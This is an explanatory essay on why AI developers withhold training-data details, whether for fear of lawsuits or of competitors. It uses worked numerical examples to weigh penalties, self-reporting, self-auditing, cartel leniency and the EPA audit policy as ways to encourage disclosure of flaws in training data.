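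Competition, rather than fear of lawsuits, could explain why AI companies keep their training data secret, and documents from Anthropic's case make this plausible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective route to a world-class model, and it tested mixtures with more books, fewer books and different books. A competitor would pay a lot for those results, and a full account of the training data would reveal them. The authors' complaint quotes James Betker, an AI researcher, who wrote that a model's behaviour is determined by "your dataset, nothing else". A company that believes this would keep its data secret even if nobody could sue.

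OpenAI had left outsiders guessing about "books1" and "books2" by October 2020, years before Bartz sued Anthropic, so the recent wave of cases cannot have caused that secrecy. OpenAI may already have feared lawsuits, though, especially if Presser was right about LibGen.

Competition explains the nonprofits' behaviour less well, because a public-interest developer has little to gain from hiding its data from rivals. If such a developer publishes less than it used to, legal risk is a better explanation. Baack and colleagues note that many open projects are run by volunteers with no legal entity behind them, which can leave individual contributors exposed to legal liability.

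Some open developers have responded by changing what they publish. After The Pile, EleutherAI began work on the Common Pile, a dataset made only of openly licensed material. The work is slow because it is hard to establish what can be used. A web page may carry a free licence that does not cover a photograph on it, and software cannot reliably detect this. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are out of copyright in the United States because nobody renewed their registration, but no one has identified which ones.

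Legal risk probably explains much of nonprofits' retreat from publishing training data, while competition alone might explain why the largest companies withhold theirs. If so, lower penalties would do more to bring back open datasets from nonprofits than to open up the leading companies' data. Companies guarding trade secrets would need another reason to disclose, or a way to do so in confidence.

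Better evidence could show whether developers withhold this information because they fear lawsuits or because they fear competitors. A developer afraid of lawsuits would probably hide the names of its sources but have little objection to publishing its filtering methods or the proportions of its data mixture, while one afraid of competitors would probably guard the methods and proportions most closely. Alsup's ruling also offers a test. If companies that now buy their books begin to name them, fear of copyright claims was probably holding them back. If they still don't name them, competition is the more likely reason, although contracts with data owners could have the same effect.

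The most direct evidence would be internal messages about why a company dropped the data section from a paper. Anthropic's messages show that legal worries changed which books it trained on, which is a different decision from whether to publish a list. Several companies may have messages about publication, but outsiders will probably see them only if another lawsuit reaches discovery.

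## When it pays a developer to look for a flaw and report it

The legal side of a developer's choice depends on expected cost, whether it fears lawsuits or competitors more. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer's dataset has a 0.3 probability of containing a flaw. The developer pays a penalty of 100 if the flaw is detected, and the probability of detection is 0.05 if the dataset is closed and 0.60 if it is open.

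A closed developer expects to pay 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5, and an open developer 0.3 × 0.60 × 100 = 18, so disclosure costs the developer 16.5.

### Four ways to close the gap

Lawmakers could cut the penalty for a flaw in published data to about 8.3, or raise the penalty for a flaw in closed data to 1,200. They could instead pay for enough inspections to raise the probability of detecting a flaw in closed data to 0.60. Or they could charge every developer that keeps its data closed a penalty of 16.5.

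All four changes make the two developers' expected costs equal, provided neither knows whether its data contain a flaw. The last two columns of the table show each developer's expected cost if its data do contain one.

| Change | Open, flaw uncertain | Closed, flaw uncertain | Open, flaw present | Closed, flaw present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.5 | 60 | 5 |
| Penalty of 8.3 for published flaws | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
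| Penalty of 1,200 for hidden flaws | 18 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Detection probability of 0.60 for closed data | 18 | 18 | 60 | 60 |
| Charge of 16.5 for non-disclosure | 18 | 18 | 60 | 21.5 |

A developer that already knows about its flaw will pay the charge rather than publish, because publishing would cost it 60 and secrecy 21.5. The charge would have to reach 55 before that developer would publish. But a developer that knows its data are clean will publish to avoid even a tiny charge.

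The other three changes differ in how much care they encourage. Suppose the flaw does 60 of harm to other people, such as writers whose books were copied. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that a company's penalty should equal the harm divided by the detection probability, so that on average it pays for the damage it does. By that formula, the right penalty is 100 for open data, which the open developer already faces, and 1,200 for closed data, which is twelve times what the closed developer faces. Cutting the open developer's penalty to 8.3 would give both developers an expected penalty of 5, so neither would spend more than 5 to prevent 60 of harm.

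Lawmakers can also lower the penalty for published flaws while raising the one for hidden flaws. Any such pair closes the gap if the penalty for hidden flaws is twelve times the other, for instance 600 and 50. But high penalties only work on developers that can pay them. A nonprofit that owns 200 has no more to fear from a penalty of 1,200 than from one of 200. US copyright law already allows a wide range of awards, but hiding the data does not increase the award against a copier.

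### Paying the expected penalty in advance

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled an authority that examines people at random and fines those it finds to have done something harmful. Anyone considering a harmful act compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the detection probability times the fine. Kaplow and Shavell let offenders who confess before being caught pay that expected penalty at once and skip the examination.

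A closed developer with a flaw could then report it and pay 5, or stay silent and run a 5% risk of paying 100. If the authority asks for slightly less than 5, the developer reports. Its incentive to avoid flaws stays the same because a flaw costs it about 5 on average either way.

Self-reporting saves the authority money because it has to examine fewer developers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 closed developers have a flaw. Without self-reports, the authority examines 50 developers, finds about 15 flaws and fines each of those developers 100, collecting 1,500. With self-reports, the 300 developers pay 5 each, which also raises 1,500, and the authority examines only 35 of the remaining 700. It has to keep examining some, or nobody would have a reason to report a flaw. Developers that dislike risk also gain, since they pay a fixed 5 instead of risking a fine of 100.

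In this example, the authority avoids 15 examinations but handles 285 more payments, so it saves money only if an examination costs more than 19 times as much as processing a payment. Examining a dataset of billions of items probably does cost that much.

The scheme does much less for a developer that has published its data. The open developer's expected penalty for a flaw is 60, so it owes 60 when it reports the flaw, while the closed developer owes 5. Kaplow and Shavell likewise conclude that the discount for criminals should be large if the police have little evidence and small if they have a lot. That makes sense for a burglar who would otherwise get away, but an open developer gave the authorities their evidence by publishing, and it owes twelve times as much as a result. Before either developer knows about a flaw, the open developer's expected cost is still 18 and the closed developer's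 is still 1.5.

This happens because the authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model sets one detection probability for everyone, whereas a developer changes its own by publishing or withholding its data. The authority could instead set the same penalty for a reported flaw for every developer. If that penalty were 5, both developers would report, but neither would take much care to avoid flaws. If it were 60, the closed developer would stay silent unless the penalty for an unreported flaw rose to about 1,200.

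### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell mostly assume that offenders know what they have done, though they accept that a company may not realise a chemical it uses is regulated. AI developers, too, are often unaware of flaws in their training data, and usually have to pay for a search to find them.

This analysis assumes that a search always finds a flaw if there is one. A closed developer that searches and then pays 5 to report a flaw is no better off than if it had never looked, because the flaw would have cost it 5 on average. Any search that costs money is therefore a loss. Full immunity for reported flaws helps a little, but it saves the closed developer an expected penalty of only 1.5, so the developer will search only if the search costs less than that. With the same immunity, an open developer would pay up to 18 for a search.

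A higher penalty for wilfulness makes this worse. If knowing about a flaw raises the penalty to 500, a closed developer that finds a flaw and stays silent expects to pay 0.05 × 500, or 25, instead of the 5 it expected when it didn't know.

The developer might repair the flaw instead, for example by removing the pirated books before training. If that costs 10, it is cheaper than staying silent. But before searching, the developer expects to pay an average of 0.3 × 10, or 3, for repairs, while not looking costs it only 1.5, so it will refuse to search even if the search is free. The search is worth 15 to society, because it offers a 0.3 chance of preventing 60 of harm at a repair cost of 10.

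Without the higher penalty for knowledge, the developer might accept a free search, but it would still leave the flaw in place, because 5 is less than the cost of repair. The higher penalty makes a developer repair the flaws it finds, but it also gives the developer a reason not to look for them.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) shows that this problem is general. Searching makes it more likely that the regulator will learn of a violation, so companies search less than they should, and neither strict liability nor negligence rules correct this. In one example from the paper, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines over emissions it would never have known about without the review.

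*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) described a similar problem in companies that monitor their staff. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a company where, without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one case in five. With monitoring, only three do, but the authorities detect half the cases. If the fine for each detected case is F, the company expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it. A higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive. A developer that scans its data has the same problem, since the scan leaves records.

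### Penalties for not looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine companies more for violations they never looked for. In the example, the penalty for a closed developer that hasn't searched would be 1,200. The developer would then expect to pay 18 if it did nothing, or 3 if it searched and repaired what it found. The search is therefore worth 15 to the developer, the same as its value to society.

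If searching raises the probability of detection to, say, 0.10, the penalty for a flaw that the developer found and left in place should be lower, at 600. Copyright law instead allows higher awards for wilful infringement.

The difficulty is that a regulator rarely knows who has searched. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three kinds of indirect evidence.

Regulators could base the fine on how the violation came to light. Companies that search for violations produce revealing documents, so the fine could be lower if such a document led regulators to the violation. In the article's example, the regulator catches 30% of violators that searched and 15% of those that didn't. Documents lead to 70% of the catches in the first group and 20% in the second. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when a document led to the violation and eight times the harm otherwise, the expected fine equals the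 harm for both groups. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the expected fines equal the harm only if it is one and a third times the harm.) Under such a rule, a memo about a search of the training data would reduce the developer's penalty instead of raising it.

Another sign that a company has looked for flaws is its own report, since a company that hasn't looked has nothing to report. The regulator charges 60 for a reported flaw and 1,200 for one it finds itself. This relies on honest reports, and Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies may confess to small violations to distract from large ones. Amazon's million unusable reports suggest that a regulator would also need to specify what a report must contain.

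Last, a regulator can fine a company more if it would have repaired the violation had it known about it. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this "inverse negligence", because the company pays extra for not knowing about a problem worth repairing. The rule works well for pirated books, which a developer can easily delete before training, but less well for personal data, because the regulator would need to know how much removing it from a huge dataset costs.

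Arlen and Kraakman would impose high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but leave a substantial penalty in place even for companies that do all three. Otherwise a company could do as much risky business as it liked, provided it followed the procedure. A developer, for example, could collect as much doubtful data as possible, as long as it scanned the data. They also oppose paying companies for reports, since a company could break the law to collect the reward.

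A milder reward for disclosure is less inspection in future. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, models both deliberate and accidental violations and finds that this reward leads companies to search, repair and disclose more.

Early reporting also limits the harm. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, notes that companies that report always clean up when it is worth doing, while silent ones clean up only if caught. In the example, 95 out of 100 flaws in closed data would stay in place without reporting. Repair is particularly urgent for training data because it is cheap only before training. Innes adds that governments can raise penalties for silence at no cost, and so get the same deterrence with less enforcement.

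### Why buyers do not force developers to disclose

In theory, the market could get developers to disclose flaws without any penalties. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose buyers would pay 10 less for a model if they knew its data were flawed. At first they assume each silent developer has a 0.3 chance of a flaw, so they pay 3 less. Developers with clean data publish their data to get the 3 back. Buyers then know that every developer still silent has a flaw, and they pay the full 10 less. Economists call this unravelling.

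*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives a reason why full disclosure may not happen, which is that a silent party may have nothing to tell. Suppose half of all developers have never searched their data. Among the rest, those with clean data publish their results, and those with a flaw, 15% of all developers, stay silent. Then 65% of developers are silent, and fewer than half of those have a flaw, so buyers pay them about 4.6 less. A developer that knows about its flaw saves about 5.4 by staying silent, because buyers can't tell it from one that never looked.

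The 4.6 discount for silence also gives the others a reason to search, because they can publish a clean result and hide a bad one. Seven times out of ten the result is clean and they avoid the discount, so a search is worth about 3.2. If the law made them publish every result, silence would mean only that a developer had not looked, and buyers would pay 3 less. A developer that searched would lose 10 three times out of ten, which also averages 3, so it would have no reason to pay for a search. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reaches the same paradoxical conclusion in general: sellers will test and disclose unless they are required to disclose their results.

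Shavell (1994) is less worried about this. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* finds that sellers search too much when disclosure is voluntary, and that mandatory disclosure by sellers is better for society. The example shows why, since the developer gains the 3.2 even if it never repairs anything. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is not ideal if owners know more than buyers before investigating. Developers usually know more, since they know which websites they copied from.

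Developers are more likely to search their training data too little than too much, because the penalties discourage searching and the benefits go mostly to other people. A law that requires them to publish whatever they find should therefore also require them to search. US law on child abuse images requires reporting but not searching.

Even without Dye's objection, unravelling would be weak here. For it to work, buyers must be able to check a developer's claims, and it is much easier to prove that a dataset contains a pirated book than that it contains none. A developer that chooses its own test can also choose an easy one. *Test Design*, a theoretical study of certification, finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what to reveal. Many of the people harmed are also not customers, so they can't respond to a developer's silence by paying less. A company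 buying a chatbot may not care whose résumé was in the training data.

Buyers may also give too little weight to a developer's silence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* argues that when share prices don't fully reflect what a company's silence implies, companies face less pressure to disclose, so they disclose less. It also lists the cost of giving information to competitors among the reasons unravelling can fail.

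When companies can be sued for withholding bad news, investors may read silence as good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that these companies disclose less of their good news, though stricter law may still improve the information investors get overall. Similarly, if developers had to report known flaws, buyers might take silence as a sign of clean data, when it could equally mean that nobody had looked.

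### Where training data do not fit the models

In Kaplow and Shavell's model there is one authority, and confessing to it settles the matter. A developer with a flaw may owe money to a data protection regulator and to thousands of copyright owners, and a discount from the regulator doesn't limit what the owners can claim. Suppose the closed developer pays the regulator 5 and its report becomes public, making owners as likely to sue it as an open developer. It now expects to pay 65 in total, compared with 5 if it had said nothing.

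Reporting one flaw can also expose others. Books3 led the authors who sued Anthropic to its much larger pirate libraries. Suppose a closed developer has ten separate flaws, each with a penalty of 100 and a detection probability of 0.05. If reporting one of them raises the detection probability of the other nine to 0.60, the report adds 495 to the developer's expected penalties, while full immunity for the reported flaw would save it only 5.

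Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a search finds every flaw, but no scan of billions of items does. A search that finds only half the flaws is still worth making, because under the penalty of 1,200 it saves the closed developer 7.5 on average, down from 15. But some developers will search carefully, miss a flaw and still face the full 1,200, which a court may well refuse to impose.

Finally, nobody knows the detection probabilities, and some remedies depend on them much more than others. If the probability for closed data is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the right penalty for a hidden flaw falls from 1,200 to 600, while the non-disclosure charge that closes the gap falls only from 16.5 to 15. A regulator that has to guess would make a smaller mistake with the charge, though the charge would still not change the behavior of a developer that knows what is in its data.

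## Leniency for cartel members who confess

Competition authorities also have to punish violations they seldom find on their own, so many spare the first offender who confesses. The violators are cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices, rigging bids or sharing out customers. Customers see only the price and can't tell whether the sellers set it together. Almost everyone who knows about the agreement profits from it, so the evidence is about as hard to reach as the contents of a closed dataset.

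Cartel agreements are crimes under US law. Executives face up to ten years in prison, and companies face fines of up to $100 million, or up to twice what the cartel gained or its victims lost, according to *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

### The US policy of 1978 and its revision

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department first offered leniency in 1978. A company that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors kept wide discretion over whether to grant leniency (U.S. Department of Justice, *Fighting Cartels*). About one company a year applied. None of these applications exposed an international cartel or a large domestic one, according to *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010), a speech by the official who then oversaw the division's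 criminal cases.

In August 1993 the division made three changes. Leniency became automatic for a qualifying company if no investigation had begun. A company could also get leniency after an investigation had started. And the division promised not to prosecute any officer, director or employee who came forward with the company and cooperated. The company still has to admit the crime, stop taking part in it, help prosecute the others and compensate victims.

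The yearly figures in GAO's audit show how companies responded.

| Fiscal years | Applications per year | Successful applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 policy | about 1 | not given |
| 1994–1997 | 5.5 | 18 of 22 |
| 1998–2002 | 10.6 | 38 of 53 |
| 2003–2005 | 25 | 33 of 75 |
| 2006–2010 | 11.2 | 50 of 56 |

Hammond describes a "nearly twenty-fold" increase, which is somewhat overstated. The average over the 17 years is about 12 a year, and the rise took several years. Fines were also growing. In 1991 the average corporate fine for an antitrust offence was a little under $320,000. In 1996 the food company Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million, and in 1999 the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million for leading a vitamin cartel. The new rules therefore don't explain the whole increase, and Hammond doesn't claim they do. He says any leniency programme needs severe penalties,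 a high risk of detection and predictable treatment.

The European Commission revised its leniency programme in much the same way. In Hammond's view, the first version, in 1996, was too unpredictable to draw many confessions. In 2002 the Commission began granting automatic immunity to the first company to confess, as Marx and Zhou describe in a study of mergers between cartel members. Companies that confess later can still get a smaller fine in Europe, whereas the US programme spares only one company per cartel.

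In April 2022 the Justice Department tightened its conditions for leniency. Since 1993 a company had needed to end its part in the cartel promptly. Now it must also report promptly once it discovers a possible violation, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, and improve its compliance programme, as Crowell & Moring's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants* notes. Jonathan Kanter, who then ran the antitrust division, said that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed" did not deserve leniency. The change leaves a guilty company less time to weigh its chances. It may also discourage internal investigations, because a company that hasn't discovered a violation can't be late in reporting it. Pfaff and Sanchirico made the same argument about environmental audits.

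### Why members race to confess

Suppose two companies ran a cartel that has just broken down. As in the earlier examples, the fine is 100 and the authority has a 0.05 chance of finding the violation on its own. The authority spares the first company to confess and fines the other in full. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so its expected fine is 50.

| Expected fines | B stays silent | B confesses |
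|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A pays 5, B pays 5 | A pays 100, B pays 0 |
| A confesses | A pays 0, B pays 100 | A pays 50, B pays 50 |

Company A does better by confessing, whatever B does. Confessing saves it 5 on average if B stays silent and 50 if B confesses. B is in the same position, so both confess and each pays 50 on average, compared with 5 if both had stayed silent. The authority learns of a cartel that it otherwise had a one in twenty chance of finding.

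A cartel that is still making money is harder to break. Suppose it would earn each company another 20. If both stay silent, each is 15 ahead after the expected fine, while a company that confesses alone ends up with nothing. A should now stay silent unless it thinks B is more than about 23% likely to confess. If the authority raised its chance of detecting the cartel without a confession to 30%, each company's expected fine would exceed its profit by 10, and A should confess even if it were certain that B would stay silent.

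Prosecutors therefore want cartel members to distrust one another. Hammond imagines five members calling an emergency meeting that only four attend. The fifth may have missed a plane or be talking to the government, and the others have to decide whether to wait and find out.

A company that confesses even a few hours after the first gets no leniency in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A company that suspects a violation can ask for a "marker", which holds its place, often for 30 days, while its lawyers investigate. Hammond (2002) wrote in *Status Report* that rivals sometimes applied less than one business day after the first applicant. According to the same document, among makers of graphite electrodes, which steel furnaces use, the first company to confess paid no criminal fine, the second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million.

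Under a policy called Amnesty Plus, the division also rewards a company that is under investigation for one cartel and reports another. The company pays no fine for the cartel it reports and gets a discount on its fine for the first. The policy leads to many new cases. In 2002 about 30 grand juries were investigating suspected international cartels, and more than half of those investigations had begun with evidence from a case in a different industry.

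Amnesty Plus would suit a developer with several flaws in its data, because reporting one can expose the rest. If it could claim immunity for every flaw it volunteered, it would have a reason to report them all together.

### Counting cartels that nobody found

Frequent applications show that companies use a leniency policy, but not that it deters cartels, because a policy could attract many confessions even as cartels became more common. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so researchers make inferences from those that authorities catch.

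*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used every US cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. Its reasoning is that a policy that both detects and deters cartels should produce a jump in discoveries followed by a fall. Suppose 100 cartels exist and the authority finds 10% of them a year, or 10. If leniency doubles the detection rate to 20%, the authority finds 20 in the first year, because those cartels have already formed. If companies then form fewer cartels and the number drops to 50, the authority finds 10 a year again.

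Miller found that cartel discoveries rose as soon as the 1993 revision took effect and then returned to their earlier level. *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD (Lapenta, 2023), reports that the rise still appeared after Miller allowed for the business cycle, the division's budget and the size of fines.

The rise in discoveries is good evidence that leniency helped detection, but the fall is weaker evidence of deterrence, because discoveries would also have returned to 10 if the detection rate had fallen back to 10% while all 100 cartels continued. The method also assumes that the cartels authorities find resemble the ones they miss. Lapenta cites EU and US studies suggesting that the share of undetected cartels is high and has been fairly stable for decades, though these studies also depend on strong assumptions.

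Researchers can also look at how long discovered cartels had lasted. If a new policy destabilises cartels, it should break up the fragile ones first, so cartels found soon afterwards should be older on average and those found later should be younger. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner, 2009) applied tests of this kind to the EU's 1996 programme. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter and the Commission was better informed, but Brenner found no evidence in the number or duration of detected cartels that the programme had destabilised them. The sample was small, at 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003 according to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), and the EU introduced automatic immunity only near the end of that period. Brenner's result is therefore better evidence about discretionary leniency than about the later programme.

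Borrell et al. had a better comparison because the EU and Spain introduced leniency at different times. They found that leniency destabilised existing cartels at first and discouraged new ones later.

*Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) found, in 16 years of Commission decisions, that companies in Europe often confess long after their cartel has collapsed. That fits the example above, in which members have no profits left to protect once the cartel is over. It also means some of the information arrives after most of the harm is done.

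### Cartels in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sees every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, had subjects play rival sellers who could agree on a price by naming ranges they would accept until they settled on one price or ran out of time. With leniency, subjects formed fewer cartels, and those that formed were less successful at raising prices and never lasted more than one round.

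*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which pairs of subjects chose whether to discuss prices before setting them. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices of those that formed. Leniency reduced the number further, though prices in the surviving cartels stayed high. Subjects reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when the experimenters paid a reward for reporting. This result counts against Arlen and Kraakman, who oppose paying companies for reports, although a laboratory subject can't set up a cartel just to collect the reward, as a company might.

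These subjects could say little to one another. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let subjects talk freely and found little effect of leniency. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, consider the evidence from experiments with unrestricted communication mixed. People who can talk can reassure each other, which in the example keeps A's estimate of the chance of betrayal below 23%. Real executives can talk as much as they like, so experiments with free conversation are probably more realistic. But executives also risk prison, which no experiment can imitate.

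### When confessions crowd out other enforcement

*When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) models an authority that has limited staff, accepts every leniency case and wins fewer of its other cases as its workload grows. Most other models assume that the authority looks for cartels as hard after introducing leniency as it did before.

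The leniency cases come from cartels that were already collapsing. Prosecuting them punishes the members but doesn't end any working cartels, as the cases the authority no longer wins would have. Leniency still deters some new cartels, because members know they will face a race to confess when theirs breaks down. If fines are low and leniency cases take nearly as much work as others, this deterrence is too small to make up for the lost cases, and the number of cartels rises even as many members apply for leniency.

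Harrington and Chang think some jurisdictions could plausibly meet both conditions, though their evidence is anecdotal. They cite the European Commission for its heavy workload, since one account describes about 60 cartel staff with 50 cartel cases. They cite Chile, among others, for low fines. The maximum fine there was around $25 million, while a suspected cartel covered a chicken market with annual sales of about $1 billion. They recommend handling leniency cases quickly so that staff have time for other cases.

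Amazon's million reports to NCMEC show the same danger for training data. If any report protected a developer, a regulator might spend its time sorting reports and never inspect the developers that filed none. Harrington and Chang also warn that partial leniency is of no use to companies if the risk of detection is too low. In the two-company example, if the first confessor still owed 10, both companies would keep quiet about their collapsed cartel as long as they trusted each other, because silence costs only 5.

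### Customers who sue the company that confessed

Customers can sue even a company that escapes every fine. In the United States they can recover treble damages, which are three times their loss. They can also collect the full amount from any one member of the cartel, which then has no right to make the others contribute.

Suppose each company in the example owes its customers 30 in damages once the cartel comes to light. A then loses 30 if it alone confesses and 6.5 if both companies stay silent. If the cartel has already collapsed, A should confess only if it thinks B is more than about 32% likely to confess, whereas without the damages it should always confess.

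Congress responded in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act. A successful leniency applicant pays customers only for the actual damage it caused, and they can't collect the other members' share from it. In return, it has to give them its documents, access to its witnesses and a full account of what it knows. If this cuts the first confessor's damages in the example from 30 to 10, A should confess once it thinks B is more than about 6% likely to do so.

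The law's effect was hard to see. GAO found that companies and individuals filed 78 applications in the six fiscal years before the law and 81 in the six after it. But successful applications that revealed a cartel unknown to the division rose from 17 to 33. Division officials weren't sure why. The same law had raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine tenfold, and leniency programmes were spreading abroad. GAO asked lawyers for four of the later applicants about the limit on damages, and all said it had mattered, but less than prison or fines.

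The limit also attracted weak reports. Applicants withdrew or the division rejected 19 of the 25 applications filed in fiscal 2005, 17 of them because there had been no crime. Officials thought companies had rushed to report borderline conduct. They credit much of the later improvement to the growing use of markers, which let a company find out whether it has anything to confess before it formally applies.

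The limit on damages would matter more to an AI developer than it did to these companies. Most training data flaws are unlikely to lead to prison, and the largest known settlement over one, Anthropic's $1.5 billion, was with private claimants. A regulator's offer to waive its own fine would have been worth very little to Anthropic.

The EU's 2014 damages directive made private claims easier and gave companies that had confessed two protections. A company with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers, unless the other cartel members can't compensate the remaining victims. Courts also may not order anyone to hand over the statement it made to the competition authority. These protections are incomplete because customers can use the authority's published decision, and other information in the decision may no longer count as confidential after some years.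 Lapenta notes that the confessing company also tends to be sued first, because it seldom appeals and the decision becomes final against it sooner.

Leniency applications fell over the same years, by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021 and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete figures. The timing fits the view that damages claims were deterring companies from applying. Lapenta describes a 2021 experiment by Bodnar and colleagues in which subjects playing three rival sellers applied for leniency less often when customers could claim damages, though the drop was not statistically significant. Their cartels also became more stable.

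Damages claims are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in leniency applications. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently made private damages claims possible. Applications declined in most of these countries, but in some the decline had started earlier. Applications also declined in the United States, which had not changed its rules on private claims. Other explanations are that leniency had deterred cartels, that authorities had come to rely on confessions and stopped looking for cartels themselves, and that applying in many countries at once had become expensive. The pandemic cut applications by 46% in 2020.

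The decline has since partly reversed. Authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to OECD (2025). That was 58% more than in 2022. The OECD's latest figures, which leave out the United States, show that applications then fell by 20% in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes puts applications in 2024 about 37% below their 2015 level.

The damages rules were still in place during the recovery, so they can't have made leniency worthless. All three UK cartel cases in 2025 and two of the European Commission's three began with a leniency applicant, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. The applicant in a case about car batteries reportedly avoided a fine of $1.13 billion, enough to cover many lawsuits.

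### Who could race to report a training data flaw

A cartel needs at least two members, but a developer can copy pirated books alone, and then it has no partner who might confess first. In the last version of the example, the fine is 100, damages are 30, and whoever confesses first gets a reduction to 10. Either of two companies should confess if it sees even a 6% chance that the other will. A lone developer with the same numbers should stay silent, because silence costs it 6.5 and confession costs 10. If lawmakers copied the leniency rule without the rivalry, they would bear the cost of the programme but get few confessions.

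Data suppliers could give developers a rival in the race to confess. If a company sells scraped or pirated text to a developer, both may be liable and both know where the text came from. A rule that spared only the first to report would give each a reason to distrust the other. A supplier with several customers is especially useful to a regulator because its sales records name all of them. Each customer would have to worry that the supplier, or another customer with the same worry, would report first. Two developers that train a model together on pooled data are in much the same position as a two-member cartel.

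A cartel member's confession can implicate the other members, but a developer's admission that it trained on a public dataset such as Books3 proves nothing about anyone else who downloaded a copy. A regulator could still offer leniency to the first developer to confess, but the others would have little reason to hurry.

Former staff know a great deal, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* lets individuals apply for leniency on their own. A company therefore has to worry that its own executives, as well as its rivals, will confess. This works because executives risk prison. An engineer who downloaded a dataset on a manager's instructions usually risks much less, although music publishers have now sued two of Anthropic's leaders personally. Such an engineer gains little from immunity, and may need protection from retaliation or a reward to come forward.

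Of the 21 antitrust specialists GAO interviewed, nine thought rewards could increase detection and deterrence, while 11 said rewards could interfere with the division's enforcement. All 16 who took a position on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation supported it.

If 20 people know about a flaw and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. That would raise the closed developer's detection probability more than sixfold from 0.05. The developer could respond by telling fewer people, as cartels may do when penalties rise. But this would be harder for it than for a cartel, because engineers need to know what is in a dataset to filter it and remove duplicates.

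## The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy

Like a lone AI developer, and unlike a cartel member, a company that pollutes on its own has no partner who might confess first. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and repair their own violations. It also inspects companies, so those that stay silent risk being caught. Companies reported thousands of violations in the policy's first few years, but most were failures to file paperwork.

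EPA needs companies to audit themselves because they have far more to check than inspectors could manage. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas plants and collected at least four million measurements. After the Coors case and others like it, companies argued that audits only brought them fines and called for protection.

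### The discount and its conditions

EPA responded in December 1995 with a policy that it later revised as *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000). A civil penalty includes the economic benefit, which is the money a company saved or gained by breaking the law, for example by putting off the purchase of a filter. The rest of the penalty is punishment, and EPA waives all of it if the company meets nine conditions.

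| Condition | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An audit or a compliance system found the violation |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or court order required the check that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | It told EPA in writing within 21 days |
| Independent discovery | It reported before an inspection, a third party's complaint, a whistleblower's report or imminent discovery by a regulator |
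| Correction | It repaired the violation within 60 days, or warned EPA that it needed longer, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeats | The site had no similar violation in the past three years, and the company no such pattern across its sites in the past five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger and broke no court order or settlement |
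| Cooperation | It gave EPA the information it asked for |

A company that meets every condition except the first, perhaps because an employee noticed the problem by chance, gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. EPA generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that meets the other eight conditions, unless its managers knowingly took part in the violation or chose to ignore it. Individuals can still face charges, and the Justice Department makes the final decision on whether to prosecute the company.

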